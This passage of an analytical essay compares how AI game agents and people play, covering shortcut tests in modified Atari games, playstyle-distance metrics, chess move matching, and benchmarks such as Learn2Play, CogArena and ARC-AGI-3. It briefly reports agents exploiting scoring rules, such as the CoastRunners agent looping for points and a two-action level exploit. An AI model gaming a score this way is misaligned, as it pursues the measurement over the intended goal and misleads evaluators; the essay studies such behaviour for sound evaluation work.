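The formula has a weakness in common with the human-normalized score, which is that a small denominator inflates everything. It also assumes that the two versions offer about the same number of points. In Frostbite the agents' score only slips from 313 to 265 when the ice stops moving, which seems like mild damage. But new agents trained on that version score 991, so the old ones are missing most of what the easier game offers. It is therefore worth computing a second number, the share of a retrained agent's advantage over random play that the original agent achieves:

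$$\frac{A_{\text{var}}}{A_{\text{new}}}$$

where $A_{\text{new}}$ is the advantage, on the variation, of an agent trained on it. This is 22% in Frostbite, 20% in lazy-enemy Pong, 15% in the new Ms. Pac-Man maze and 70% in Freeway with aligned cars.

In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong the second number is undefined, because the retrained agents score zero too. The agents trained on the original Kangaroo had never learned to reach the top of the level. *JAXtari* uses the same game to illustrate an agent that overfits to punching monkeys on the first floor. Such an agent can't score once the monkeys are gone. Even training on the variation doesn't help, presumably because an agent that starts with random moves never climbs far enough to earn a point. The 100% drop is informative, but it exposes something closer to a narrow way of scoring than to a misleading cue. An event log of the original game would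 also have shown this.

### The 2025 study and its human players

In 2025, Delfosse and colleagues extended the comparison to 17 games and several training algorithms. (The number of variations is 30 in the paper's text but 32 in a table and a figure caption.) They also ran a much larger human study. They recruited 160 people, kept the data from 128, and compared people's scores on the original and simplified versions of 15 games.

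The agents generally performed much worse on modified versions of the games that people found no harder. On the project page, Delfosse and Blüml (2025) point out that agents failed to cross a road on which no cars were driving and failed to catch the ball in Pong when the opponent was easier to beat.

The size of the drop depended heavily on the algorithm. Based on the scores in the study's appendix, performance in lazy-enemy Pong fell by about 86% for DQN but only 10% for IMPALA, a method that collects experience from many copies of a game in parallel. Human performance rose by about 55%. So an agent can learn to use the opponent's paddle as a shortcut in Pong, but it won't necessarily do so, and a finding about "deep reinforcement learning agents" may not apply to the specific agent a claim is about.

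IMPALA also stayed above the human baseline on average across the variations. This is an exception to the claim in the paper's title, although a few very high scores could account for the average.

Object-centric agents, which receive a list of objects and their positions instead of pixels, lost less performance than pixel-based agents when the game was changed. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from how the changed game looks. But object-centric agents can still use the shortcut in Pong, because the opponent's paddle is on the list.

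The comparison probably favors people, because every participant played the original first and the variation second, so any gain includes the benefit of practice. In the smaller study, people's Freeway scores rose 35%, from 21.7 to 29.3, when all the cars were painted one color, a change that shouldn't make crossing the road any easier. Practice may explain the rise, though with so few players it could also be chance. Participants in the 2025 study, unlike the agents, also saw a description of the change.

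Having half of the participants play the variation first, or adding a control group that plays the original twice, would account for the practice effect. Neither change seems likely to overturn the main result, because practice can turn a small loss into a small gain but can hardly offset an 80% drop.

The 2026 follow-up, *JAXtari*, rebuilds more than 45 Atari games in editable code, which allows changes that HackAtari can't make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on a wider range of variations. Performance fell on most variations, including simplifications and changes to the graphics alone, and rarely improved. This repeats the earlier finding with new software, but both studies come from largely the same group in Darmstadt, so a replication by an unrelated group would carry more weight.

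### Heatmaps of what a network attends to

Looking inside the agent would be quicker than building variations of every game. A heatmap marks the parts of the screen that most influenced the network's choice of action. Some methods of making one blur a small area and measure how much the output changes, and others trace the output back through the network's layers to the pixels.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading the body language of the people around it. One of its cases is an agent that plays Video Pinball, a game in which DQN has a human-normalized score of 2,539%. The agent ignores the paddles meant to keep the ball in play and steers the ball entirely by nudging the table, just gently enough to avoid the "tilt" penalty.

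At first the heatmaps highlight a pipe at the top right of the table, and the agent sends the ball through that pipe exactly four times. Each pass changes a row of icons at the bottom of the screen. After the fourth, the screen flashes, and the highlighted area moves from the icons to a pipe at the top left. The agent seems to use the icons to tell when it has finished with the first pipe.

This is a good use of heatmaps, because the agent's behavior supports the interpretation. But a log of its actions would have been enough to show that it never uses the paddles. The nudging is within the rules and earns genuine points, so it is an alien strategy. The heatmaps don't show whether it would still work if the game were changed.

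Heatmaps can mislead because they show that an object matters to an agent's decision but not how the network uses it. In Pong, the maps in the 2024 studies highlight the ball and both paddles, as one would hope from an agent that understands the game. In the model above, an agent with $w = 0.5$ would produce such a map, and one with $w = 0.9$ might too, but only the first collapses when the opponent freezes.

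The earlier paper *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) found almost the opposite pattern in a different Pong agent, which beat the computer opponent more than 95% of the time. As the ball approached, this agent attended to very little besides its own paddle, "not even the ball". The researchers attributed this to the ball and the opponent moving deterministically, so that the agent hardly needs to watch them, and concluded that it had overfitted to this particular opponent. They may well have been right, but the saliency map alone doesn't prove it. Changing the opponent would have tested it directly.

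Heatmaps are more useful for suggesting what to change. If a map highlights the opponent's paddle, researchers can test the agent with the paddle frozen. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines the two methods. It tracks how much attention agents give to each object during training and, for Breakout, tests ten agents per algorithm on altered versions of the game after every million training steps. This makes it possible to check whether attention and robustness change together.

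### Shortcut or narrow training?

The main objection to this method is that a drop in score needn't reveal a shortcut. The agent has only ever seen one version of the game, whereas people come to Freeway already knowing about roads and parked cars. A neural network can behave erratically on any unfamiliar input, so an agent that relied on the ball all along may still fail when the opponent stops moving, because the pictures are unlike anything in its training.

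Good evidence supports this objection. *JAXtari* notes that small differences in implementation, or even in random number generation, prevent policies from transferring directly between separate versions of the same game. If an agent can fail on a close copy of its own game, its failure on a variation doesn't identify the cause. In Freeway, the PPO agents lose 22% of their score when only the cars' color changes, so the 35% they lose when the cars drive in line can't all come from reliance on the usual traffic pattern.

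Several controls can separate the two explanations. For Pong they look like this:

| Control | If the agent uses the opponent's paddle | If training was merely narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Recolor the opponent but let it move normally | Score mostly holds if the agent still recognizes the paddle | Score may fall |
| Place the frozen opponent at different heights | Agent's paddle follows those heights | Agent's paddle follows neither object reliably |
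| Train without access to the opponent's position, then freeze it | Score holds | Not a clear test, since the unfamiliar input is gone too |
| Train with varied colors and speeds but a normal opponent | Drop remains, because the cue still works in training | Drop shrinks |

Training a new agent on the variation should come first. This shows whether the same method can learn the changed game, though it doesn't distinguish a shortcut from narrow training. In lazy-enemy Pong the new agents score 18.1, so the changed game is playable. In Kangaroo they score zero, so the original agents' drop in score has no simple interpretation.

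The second control is probably the most informative because it separates the two cues. In ordinary Pong, the heights of the ball and the opponent are nearly identical, so even more data cannot separate their effects. With a frozen opponent, the heights vary independently, and regressing the agent's paddle height on both estimates $w$. An agent that follows the opponent will consistently move to the wrong place, while one that is merely confused will move inconsistently.

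The platform game CoinRun is an especially clear example. In training, the coin is at the end of the level, so an agent earns the same reward whether it goes for the coin or just runs to the end. *HackAtari* cites an earlier experiment in which agents had learned to run to the end. An agent that runs skillfully past a coin placed elsewhere has learned a different goal. Unfamiliar images are a poor explanation for why it misses the coin, because it can still play well.

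Delfosse and colleagues used a version of the third control in their 2024 study. Their agents list the objects on the screen, compute relations such as the distance between two of them, and then choose an action with a decision tree. A person can delete any of these inputs. In Pong, removing the opponent's position from the distance calculations forced the agents to rely on features such as the ball, and corrected the problem. The agents can therefore play without the cue. Together with the failures both when the opponent was hidden and when it was motionless, this makes the shortcut the best explanation in Pong. Most of the other variations lack such specific evidence, so "fails on a simpler version" is a safer description of those results than "uses a shortcut".

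The PPO agents may be following the wrong paddle, or they may fail just because an opponent that stands still is unfamiliar. The difference matters most to someone trying to repair the agents, since the first problem calls for removing a cue and the second for more varied training. It matters less for a "superhuman" claim, because in either case their 21–5 wins are evidence about Pong against one particular opponent.

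Testing for shortcuts takes little computing once the variations exist. In *JAXtari*, testing the trained agents on all the variations took two hours on a graphics processor, compared with 180 for the main training runs. Thinking of the right change is harder, and an agent that passes every test in the collection may still depend on a cue that nobody has thought to alter.

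## Measuring how far an agent's play lies from human play

Researchers can find a scoring loop by reading an event log or a shortcut by changing the game, but both methods work best when someone already suspects what the agent is doing. A general measure of how differently two players behave could flag strange play that nobody thought to look for. It wouldn't measure whether the play is good, but researchers could use it to choose which agents to examine more closely.

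### Playstyle Distance

Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, proposed a measure of this kind called Playstyle Distance. It compares what two players do in the same situation, using only recordings of their screens and actions:

1. Record each player's screens and the action the player took on each one.
2. Group similar screens into a limited number of states.
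3. Find the states that both players visited, and count how often each player chose each action there.
4. Measure the distance between the two players' action frequencies in each shared state.
5. Average these distances, giving more weight to states that the players visited often.

Grouping the screens is the hard part, because two players rarely see exactly the same picture. Even an 8-by-8-pixel image with 16 shades of gray has $16^{64}$ possible versions. Lin and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to compress each screen into a short code, and to reconstruct the screen and predict the player's action from that code. Screens with the same code count as the same state. The researchers recommend about a million possible codes ($2^{20}$).

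The measure's accuracy depends heavily on the number of possible states. In one test, researchers used it to identify which of five target speeds a program was driving at in TORCS, a racing simulator. It was right 90% of the time with $2^{16}$ possible states, but 69% with $2^8$ and 66% with $2^{64}$. With raw screens, there were no shared states, so its accuracy was 20%, the same as guessing.

Let $\pi_A(a|s)$ be the share of player A's visits to state $s$ in which A takes action $a$. For games with a fixed list of actions, the distance in one state is

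$$d(s)=\sqrt{\sum_a\big(\pi_A(a|s)-\pi_B(a|s)\big)^2}$$

If $S$ is the set of shared states and $w_A(s)$ is the share of A's screens in $S$ that belong to state $s$, then

$$D(A,B)=\sum_{s\in S}\frac{w_A(s)+w_B(s)}{2}\,d(s)$$

The result is 0 when the two players' action frequencies match in every shared state. It reaches its maximum, $\sqrt2\approx1.41$, when in every shared state one player always takes one action and the other always takes a different one. The formula treats all actions as equally different, so "left" is as far from "up-left" as it is from "fire".

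Lin and colleagues also set a minimum number of visits per state, usually two, because action frequencies from a single visit are unreliable. In one of their small examples, this minimum removes two of the three shared states and raises the distance from 0.94 to 1.23.

The researchers tested the measure by checking whether a new recording was closest to an earlier one by the same player. For six people using a speed boost in a racing game, it was 93% of the time. But each person had been asked to keep to a consistent style, which probably made them easier to tell apart than people playing naturally. For 20 agents in each of seven Atari games, accuracy ranged from 80% in Space Invaders to 99% in Asterix. These agents came from only four algorithms, so agents that differed only in their random seed often had recognizably different styles.

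### Two players with the same score

Suppose an invented game has two states, "enemy ahead" and "gem nearby", and two actions, "fire" and "move". Firing at an enemy and moving to a gem each earn 10 points, and nothing else earns any. Two players, the Fighter and the Collector, each play 100 steps:

| State | Fighter's visits | Fighter fires | Collector's visits | Collector fires | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
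| Enemy ahead | 80 | 85% | 40 | 25% | 0.85 |
| Gem nearby | 20 | 90% | 60 | 0% | 1.27 |

The Fighter shoots 68 enemies and picks up two gems, and the Collector shoots ten enemies and picks up 60 gems. Both score 700 points, so their human-normalized scores are identical. Their Playstyle Distance is

$$\frac{0.8+0.4}{2}\times0.85+\frac{0.2+0.6}{2}\times1.27\approx1.02$$

which is 72% of the maximum. An event log would separate these two players as well, but Playstyle Distance can also pick up differences that never earn points, such as how a player dodges.

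### When players share few states

Playstyle Distance ignores everything that happens outside the shared states and is undefined if there are none. This is a serious weakness for finding score exploits. In CoastRunners, a person racing normally and an agent circling in the lagoon might share only the states on the way to the lagoon. If both steer normally on that stretch, the distance between them is close to zero.

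Lin, Chiu and Wu (2024), in *Perceptual Similarity for Measuring Decision-Making Style and Policy Diversity in Games*, introduced a version that takes the other states into account. If $U$ is the set of states that at least one of the players visited and $\bar d$ is the average distance per state across the comparisons, their Playstyle Similarity is

$$\text{similarity}(A,B)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{s\in S}e^{-d(s)/\bar d}$$

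A state that both players visit adds 1 to the sum if they act identically there, and less as their actions differ more. A state that only one of them visits adds nothing. In the invented game, the similarity is 0.38. If the Collector also explores a cave that the Fighter never enters, and the cave counts as one more state, the similarity falls to 0.25 while the distance stays at 1.02.

The full method combines three ways of grouping screens, ranging from one group containing every screen to a very fine division. It identified players with over 90% accuracy from fewer than 512 observation–action pairs, or less than half an episode, across two racing games and seven Atari games. That figure measures how accurately the method matched recordings by the same player. The 2021 paper left telling people from agents for future work.

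The measure also needs far more data for some games. When Lin and colleagues applied it to the first ten moves of Go games by 200 human players, it identified the right player 97% of the time with 100 games per recording, but only 3% of the time with one.

A small overlap can mean that the players have different strategies or that the game is random. In the puzzle game 2048, new tiles appear at random, so the same player rarely sees the same board twice. Playstyle Distance correctly identified which of ten saved versions of an agent had played a game in 98.9% of cases, compared with 71.3% for Playstyle Similarity.

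It makes sense to report the distance together with the share of time the agent and the human each spend in states they both visit. Splitting one person's recordings in half and measuring the overlap between the halves shows how much overlap to expect when the strategy hasn't changed.

### Human players set the scale

A distance of 0.5 means little by itself, and similarity values can be even more confusing. In one of Lin and colleagues' comparisons, two recordings of the same TORCS program, with the same target speed and the same amount of random noise in its driving, had a similarity of only 0.075 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a low value alone doesn't show that two recordings come from different drivers. Raising the target speed from 60 to 80 lowered the similarity to 0.047.

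The same problem affects counts of different strategies. Lin and colleagues counted an episode as new if its similarity to every earlier episode was below 0.2. In Space Invaders, all 25 episodes from each of four algorithms counted as new. This result probably reflects the threshold more than the variety of the agents' play.

As with racing lines, the essential control is to measure the distance between human players in the same way. A gap of 0.5 could be perfectly ordinary in one game and very strange in another, as these constructed figures show:

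| Average distance (constructed example) | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two recordings of the same person | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Two different people | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| The agent and a person | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The agent differs from people about as much as they differ from each other in Game 1, and more than three times as much in Game 2. The other measures below need the same baseline of human-to-human differences.

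A simple test is to count the agent as one of the players and calculate each player's average distance from all the others. In a group with 20 people, an agent that played like an ordinary member would have a 1 in 21 chance, or about 5%, of having the largest average. With only five people, the chance is 1 in 6, so even a large distance from everyone is weak evidence that the agent plays differently from people.

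Recordings should be equally long, because short ones give noisy action frequencies, and the noise inflates the distance. The people should be about as skilled as the agent where possible, and all should have the same instructions. Otherwise, the agent may stand out only because it is an expert among beginners, or is playing for points while everyone else is trying to finish a race.

Even a well-calibrated distance from human play doesn't measure skill. AlphaGo's Move 37 and the CoastRunners agent's circling of the lagoon were both far from normal human play, but only Move 37 served the intended goal. A beginner's play is also far from that of experts. A large distance is a reason to check the agent's strategy against the intended goal, but a small one doesn't guarantee that the agent plays well.

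### Comparing the states players visit

A simpler approach is to ignore actions and check whether agents and people reach the same game states. Mnih and colleagues did this informally for DQN in 2015. They took states from 30 minutes of human play and two hours of agent play in Space Invaders, fed them through DQN's neural network, and plotted the activity in its last hidden layer on a two-dimensional map that placed states with similar activity close together.

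The human and agent points formed overlapping clusters. Mnih and colleagues concluded that the agent "also follows sequences of states similar to those found in human play". This is fairly weak evidence that DQN's play in Space Invaders wasn't completely unlike a human's.

One problem is that the map uses DQN's own representation. The researchers found that the network sometimes places screens close together because their expected rewards are similar, even if the screens look different. So some of the overlap could come from states that are equally valuable but not otherwise alike. The map also doesn't quantify the overlap or compare the actions that the agent and the person took.

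Space Invaders also makes overlap likely, because every screen begins with the same formation of enemies. Players with very different strategies will still see many of the same positions. Comparing several people with one another would have shown how much overlap is normal. Even strong evidence from Space Invaders would not apply to the other 48 games, including those where DQN had its highest human-normalized scores.

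### Predicting human moves

In chess, researchers can avoid the problem of unshared states by giving an agent positions from human games. They then count how often it chooses the move that the person played. If the agent chooses $m_i$ in position $i$ and the person chose $h_i$, the match rate over $N$ positions is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[m_i=h_i]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the moves match and 0 if they don't.

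*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) used this test with games from Lichess, a free chess website. The researchers built nine test sets for players rated from 1100 to 1900. Each test set had 10,000 games and about 500,000 positions. They left out the first five moves by each side, which players have often memorized, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

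Weakening a chess engine to an amateur's level does not necessarily make it play more like an amateur. The researchers tested 15 versions of Stockfish, a leading engine, each limited to a different search depth. The stronger versions were better at predicting the moves of players at almost every level, including fairly weak ones. Leela, an open-source version of AlphaZero, matched human moves more often than the limited versions of Stockfish did, but its accuracy was about the same for players of all levels.

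An agent can match people's results, and so earn a human-level normalized score, without making the decisions people make. For example, a weakened Stockfish that wins half of its games against an amateur doesn't necessarily play like an amateur.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg then used the design of AlphaZero's network to build Maia, which learns from human games and predicts a move without searching ahead. They trained nine versions, each on players in a narrow rating range. Maia predicted human moves much more accurately than Stockfish or Leela, and each version was most accurate for players rated close to those it had learned from. Researchers can therefore use Maia to compare an agent's play with the habits of people at a particular level. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the separate versions with a single model, and *A Behavior-Based Knowledge Representation Improves Prediction of Players' Moves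 in Chess* (2025) uses Maia as the baseline for a method that also tries to model how players think.

A match rate should also be compared with how often humans match each other, because people disagree about what to play. Suppose that in some position 50% of players choose one move, 30% another and 20% a third. Two random players then agree with probability $0.5^2+0.3^2+0.2^2=38\%$, while a program that always picks the most popular move matches 50% of players, so it scores higher than the average player. A high match rate therefore shows that an agent plays common moves, but not that it plays like any particular person.

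The test also doesn't measure which positions an agent would reach in its own games. An agent could choose ordinary moves in ordinary positions and still steer every game toward a kind of game that people never play.

### Asking human judges

People can also watch recordings and say whether a person or an agent is playing. This doesn't require anyone to define states or actions, and experienced players may notice patterns over several minutes that a comparison of single actions would miss.

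The judges need to see both kinds of player, and the analysis needs to count both kinds of mistake. If judges label 70% of agent recordings as "agent" but also label 60% of human recordings that way, most of the 70% comes from a general tendency to answer "agent". The difference between the two rates, here 10 percentage points, is a better measure of their ability to recognize the agent. With 100 independent judgments of each kind, its standard error is about 7 points, so this result would be compatible with the judges being unable to tell agents from humans.

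StarCraft II players posted replays of games in which they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. These replays don't work as a test of whether AlphaStar seemed human, because they don't show how often players also suspected human opponents of being AlphaStar.

Judges may also rely on cues that have nothing to do with strategy. An agent that jitters between two buttons is easy to recognize even if it makes the same plans as a person, while human-like hand movements may hide a strange strategy. Showing the recordings at a lower frame rate, or as a map of positions, removes some of these cues. Asking the judges how they recognized the agent is also useful, since "it never misses" and "it keeps going back to the same room" need different follow-up checks.

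Expertise helps judges tell agents from humans, but experts can mistake good, unfamiliar play for bad human play, as poker professionals might have done with Libratus's huge bets. Researchers should therefore ask judges separately whether the player is human or an agent and whether the play is good or bad.

### Comparing how players learn

An agent might reach the same score as a person after a very different amount of practice. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) compared learning in 300 people and several agents on 90 simple video games in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA, infers a game's rules as it plays and uses them to plan ahead. It looks for informative events, such as touching a type of object for the first time.

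They measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels that a player finishes by the number of levels finished per step. For a player who finishes $c$ of $L$ levels in $n$ steps, this is

$$\kappa=\frac{c}{L}\times\frac{c}{n}$$

Finishing all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps gives $\kappa=0.005$. For a given number of steps, the score is proportional to the square of the number of levels completed, so finishing half as many levels gives a quarter of the score.

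EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of 10 of people's in 79 of the 90 games. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people in 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient in 22. In Bait, a game about pushing boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA solved all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person. Double DQN needed 250,000 steps to solve the first two levels and hadn't solved the rest after a million steps.

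Tsividis and colleagues point out that Double DQN was never designed to learn quickly, and that people usually finish these games while the algorithm is still acting at random. EMPA has an advantage over people because it receives a description of the objects and their interactions instead of a picture, but people already know about keys and doors.

Similar learning curves are better evidence of human-like learning than similar final scores, but a factor of ten in either direction is a wide margin. Two players can also learn equally fast while exploring differently. Tsividis and colleagues say that EMPA also reproduces fine details of how people explore, which comes closer to comparing strategies.

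### Language-model agents in unfamiliar games

A language model can play a text game by reading descriptions and choosing from a list of actions. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested such agents on 20 new games with hidden and often counterintuitive rules. In one, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, while working hard doesn't. The agents couldn't rely on rules they knew from training, so they had to learn each game in five or ten attempts.

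Between 21 and 30 college students played each game through the same interface. They received extra pay for the highest scores and weren't allowed to use AI tools or code. Some agents could write programs to work out the rules.

Whether people or agents scored higher depends on which people are used as the baseline. On a scale where 100 is a reference score for each game, the best person in each game averaged 84.3. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 running in the company's Claude Code software, averaged 81.8. But the human figure takes the best of more than 20 people, while the agent's figure is the average of its highest scores in three trials. Across all participants, people averaged 43.6, below every agent setup except one.

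Li and colleagues also compared behavior, using the top three people in each game and six agent setups based on Claude Opus 5. They looked at ten games that stayed the same between attempts and measured how much players repeated themselves. If $a$ and $b$ are the action sequences from two consecutive attempts and $M$ is the total length of the parts that match in order, their similarity is

$$\frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

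where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the sequences. The average was 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents, so the agents repeated more of what they had done before. This doesn't measure how different agents are from people, because two players could repeat themselves equally often while following completely different strategies.

After a drop in score, people set a new personal best on the next attempt in 13 of 39 cases (33%), and agents did so in 52 of 238 (22%). Li and colleagues suggest that people change strategies and recover from temporary failures more often than agents do.

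The evidence for better recovery is weak. Even if all the cases were independent, which they weren't, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors. Choosing the three people with the highest peak scores also favors those who set new personal bests. And one of the six agent setups kept no memory between attempts, so it couldn't learn from a setback. A fairer comparison would include all participants and only agents with memory of their earlier attempts.

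### Human patterns in psychology experiments

*CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares language-model agents with people by giving the agents ten experiments from psychology and related fields, including a memory test, a repeated prisoner's dilemma and a foraging game. The agents work in a normal web browser, as participants in online studies do. Part of the motivation is that agents can now complete online studies and contaminate the data.

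CogArena scores each session at three levels: whether the agent finished, how well it performed, and whether its data contain patterns that people reliably produce. For performance, an agent's result $x$ on each metric becomes

$$\Phi\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the human mean and standard deviation and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Matching the average person gives 0.5. Unlike a human-normalized score, this takes into account how much people differ from one another, and it can't exceed 1.

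The third level has 39 tests for patterns in human behavior. For example, people foraging for food stay longer in one place when the next is harder to reach. Four inexpensive models each tried every experiment ten times, making 400 sessions in total. Only 167 sessions passed all the completion checks, and in those the agents showed 40% of the human patterns that could be tested. They always preferred to save more people in moral dilemmas, but they never showed the foraging pattern in the 32 sessions where it could be tested.

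The agents' response times were especially unlike people's. Agents took up to about 12 times as long as people to respond, mostly because the model had to process a screenshot before each action. Fernandez and colleagues therefore ignored absolute speed and tested patterns within a session, such as whether an agent responded faster when a choice was easier. Agents passed 30 of 217 such tests, or 14%. If their response times were unrelated to the task, they would pass about 11, or 5%, by chance. Their response times varied, so a constant delay doesn't explain the low pass rate.

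The researchers acknowledge that no people have completed CogArena's own versions of the experiments, so this result lacks a direct human comparison. Each test requires a statistically significant pattern within a single session, and some people would presumably fail too. If 90% of people pass the response-time tests, the agents' 14% is far lower, but if only 25% do, the difference is much smaller. One pattern also had a technical explanation, since agents that see single screenshots can't see dots move.

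The models were also weaker than the best available. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average pattern score of 0.66, compared with 0.49 for the four cheaper models in sessions with enough data to measure. But GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each experiment only once, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

CogArena handles one limit of distance well by separating patterns that come with good performance from those that are only preferences or biases. Staying longer when travel is demanding earns more food, so an agent that doesn't do it is playing worse. Retaliating in the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, earns less than returning to cooperation right after a defection, because the opponent used here copies the player's previous move. Agents showed 31% of the patterns that come with good performance and 66% of the preferences and biases, so they resembled people more in the patterns that are weaker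 evidence of ability.

### Equal actions with different causes

Two players can also act the same way for different reasons. In ordinary Pong, an agent that follows the ball plays almost the same way as one that follows the opponent's paddle, so the distance between their play is close to zero. Measuring it again with the opponent's paddle frozen would show the difference.

Comparing single actions can also miss a strategy that unfolds over time. An agent in a scoring loop may do what any person would do at each step, such as steering toward the nearest target. Its play is strange because it never leaves the loop. Lin and colleagues suggest that future work compare longer segments of play.

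People's actions can be just as ambiguous. In one Learn2Play game, players have to work out the rules of a machine by testing it. Of the two people with the highest peak scores, one ran 40, 17, 17, 1 and 0 tests over five attempts, and the other ran 17, 40, 0, 0 and 0. They may have stopped testing because they were confident, frustrated or tired. Li and colleagues can't tell which from the logs, but they could easily have asked the players.

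Language-model agents sometimes leave written notes that help explain their actions. In another Learn2Play game, the player chooses dishes for a king and must discover what he likes. An agent running on GPT-5 Mini served the first dish on the menu at all three banquets in three of its five attempts, even though the king sometimes rejected it. In its notes, the agent described a policy of always choosing the same position. On a menu where the first dish happened to suit the king, the agent would have made the same choice as a player who had worked out his tastes.

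## Applying the checks to language-model agents

Researchers also compare language-model agents with people, most prominently on the 135 puzzle games that *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. As in Learn2Play Bench, the games are new and players have to discover the rules. They also have to discover what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar objects. The games advance only when the player moves, so fast reactions don't help.

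When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.5%. In November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100.00%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The meaning of 100% depends on the scoring rule, which differs a lot from the one for Atari games.

### From action counts to a percentage

The score measures how few actions an agent needs to complete levels it has never seen. For the human baseline, ten members of the public tried each game. They got a fixed fee for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. The baseline for each level is the upper median of the action counts of the people who completed it, which is the third-lowest count if four or five people finished.

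The paper calls this the "upper-median best human", but it is a typical result among finishers and can be far from the best. People who gave up don't count, though, so if only four of the ten finish a level, the baseline is the third-best result of all ten. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two people completed every level of each game. The designers reworked any game that failed this test.

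If the baseline for a level is $h$ actions and the agent completes it in $a$, the level score is

$$S=\min\left(1.15,\ \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right)$$

(The formula printed in the paper caps $h/a$ at 1.15 before squaring, which would allow scores of up to 132%, but the text gives 115% as the maximum.) For a level with a baseline of 20 actions, this gives:

| Agent's actions | Squared ratio | Level score |
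|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4% | 4% |
| 40 | 25% | 25% |
| 25 | 64% | 64% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |
| 18 | 123% | 115% |
| 2 | 10,000% | 115% |

Because of the squaring, an agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets a quarter of the credit instead of half. Official runs stop at five times the human median, so an agent that completes a level gets at least about 4%. The last row is the paper's example of an exploit, in which an agent finds a way to finish in two actions. The cap keeps such an exploit from dominating the average, but it also gives the exploit the same score as play slightly more efficient than the baseline, so readers would need the action counts to tell the two apart.

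Later levels are harder and count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. Here is a constructed game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 20 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 15 | 10 | 115% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 25 | 64% | 1.92 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 25% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0% | 0 |

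The weighted scores add up to 5.47 and the weights to 15, so the agent gets 36.5% for the game. A second cap limits the game score to the weighted share of completed levels, here 10/15 or 66.7%. The benchmark score is the plain average over all games.

This avoids the worst problems of the Atari formula. The denominator is not a human-minus-random gap, so a small gap can't inflate a score as it did in Video Pinball, and no single game can contribute more than 100%. The formula can leave out random play because random play rarely solves a level. The designers aimed for random actions to solve a level at most once in 10,000 tries, although they solve the easy first level of one public game once in 355.

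### What a perfect score hides

The caps also make 100% a ceiling, and strong agents have reached it. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, describe an agent system that can write a program to model each game. They ran it with two different language models on the 25 public games, which have 183 levels in total:

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 score | 100.00% | 100.00% |
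| Total actions | 7,766 | 6,641 |
| Actions as a share of the human baseline | 45.3% | 38.8% |
| Levels at the 115% cap | 167 | 171 |
| Games in which it matched or beat the best human replay | 22 | 25 |

The Opus 5 run took 14.5% fewer actions, but both runs scored 100%. An agent that matched the baseline on every level would also score 100%, despite taking more than twice as many actions as either run.

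A perfect score can include levels on which the agent did worse than people. In a five-level game, an agent that gets 115% on the last three levels needs an average of 40% on the first two to reach 100% overall. It could take 58% more actions than the baseline on each of those two levels. The GPT-5.6 Sol run was below the cap on 16 levels, and its overall score doesn't show how far below.

Lehmann and colleagues therefore compared each run with 340 recordings of people playing the public games for the first time, with 10 to 54 recordings per game. They ranked players by levels completed and broke ties by number of actions. Averaged across games, the GPT-5.6 Sol run ranked above 98.5% of the recordings for the same game, and the Opus 5 run ranked above 100%. With so few recordings per game, these percentiles can't show much about how the runs compare with the very best human players.

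The people also had little incentive to save actions. They earned $5 for solving a game, however many actions it took, and had about 20 minutes per game, so trying a button was quicker than working out what it might do. Tycho's designers built it to use few actions, and it could compute for as long as its computing budget allowed before acting. Some of its lead probably comes from this difference in aims, as may have happened in CoastRunners. A few participants did restart levels they had already solved so that they could finish more efficiently. Paying a second group for every action saved would show how much lower the baseline could go.

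The public games are also easier than the private ones. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that results on the public games aren't a valid measure of progress, and the benchmark's designers released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Tycho worked out its own moves, but its developers had used five of the 25 games while building it. Tycho's runs are therefore good evidence about what the cap hides, but weaker evidence about how it would do on unfamiliar games.

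ARC Prize's own tests showed a similar pattern. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model took fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once leading models understand a game, they usually play about as efficiently as people do. It had expected action efficiency to keep separating people from AI even after agents could complete the games.

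### One model, two scores

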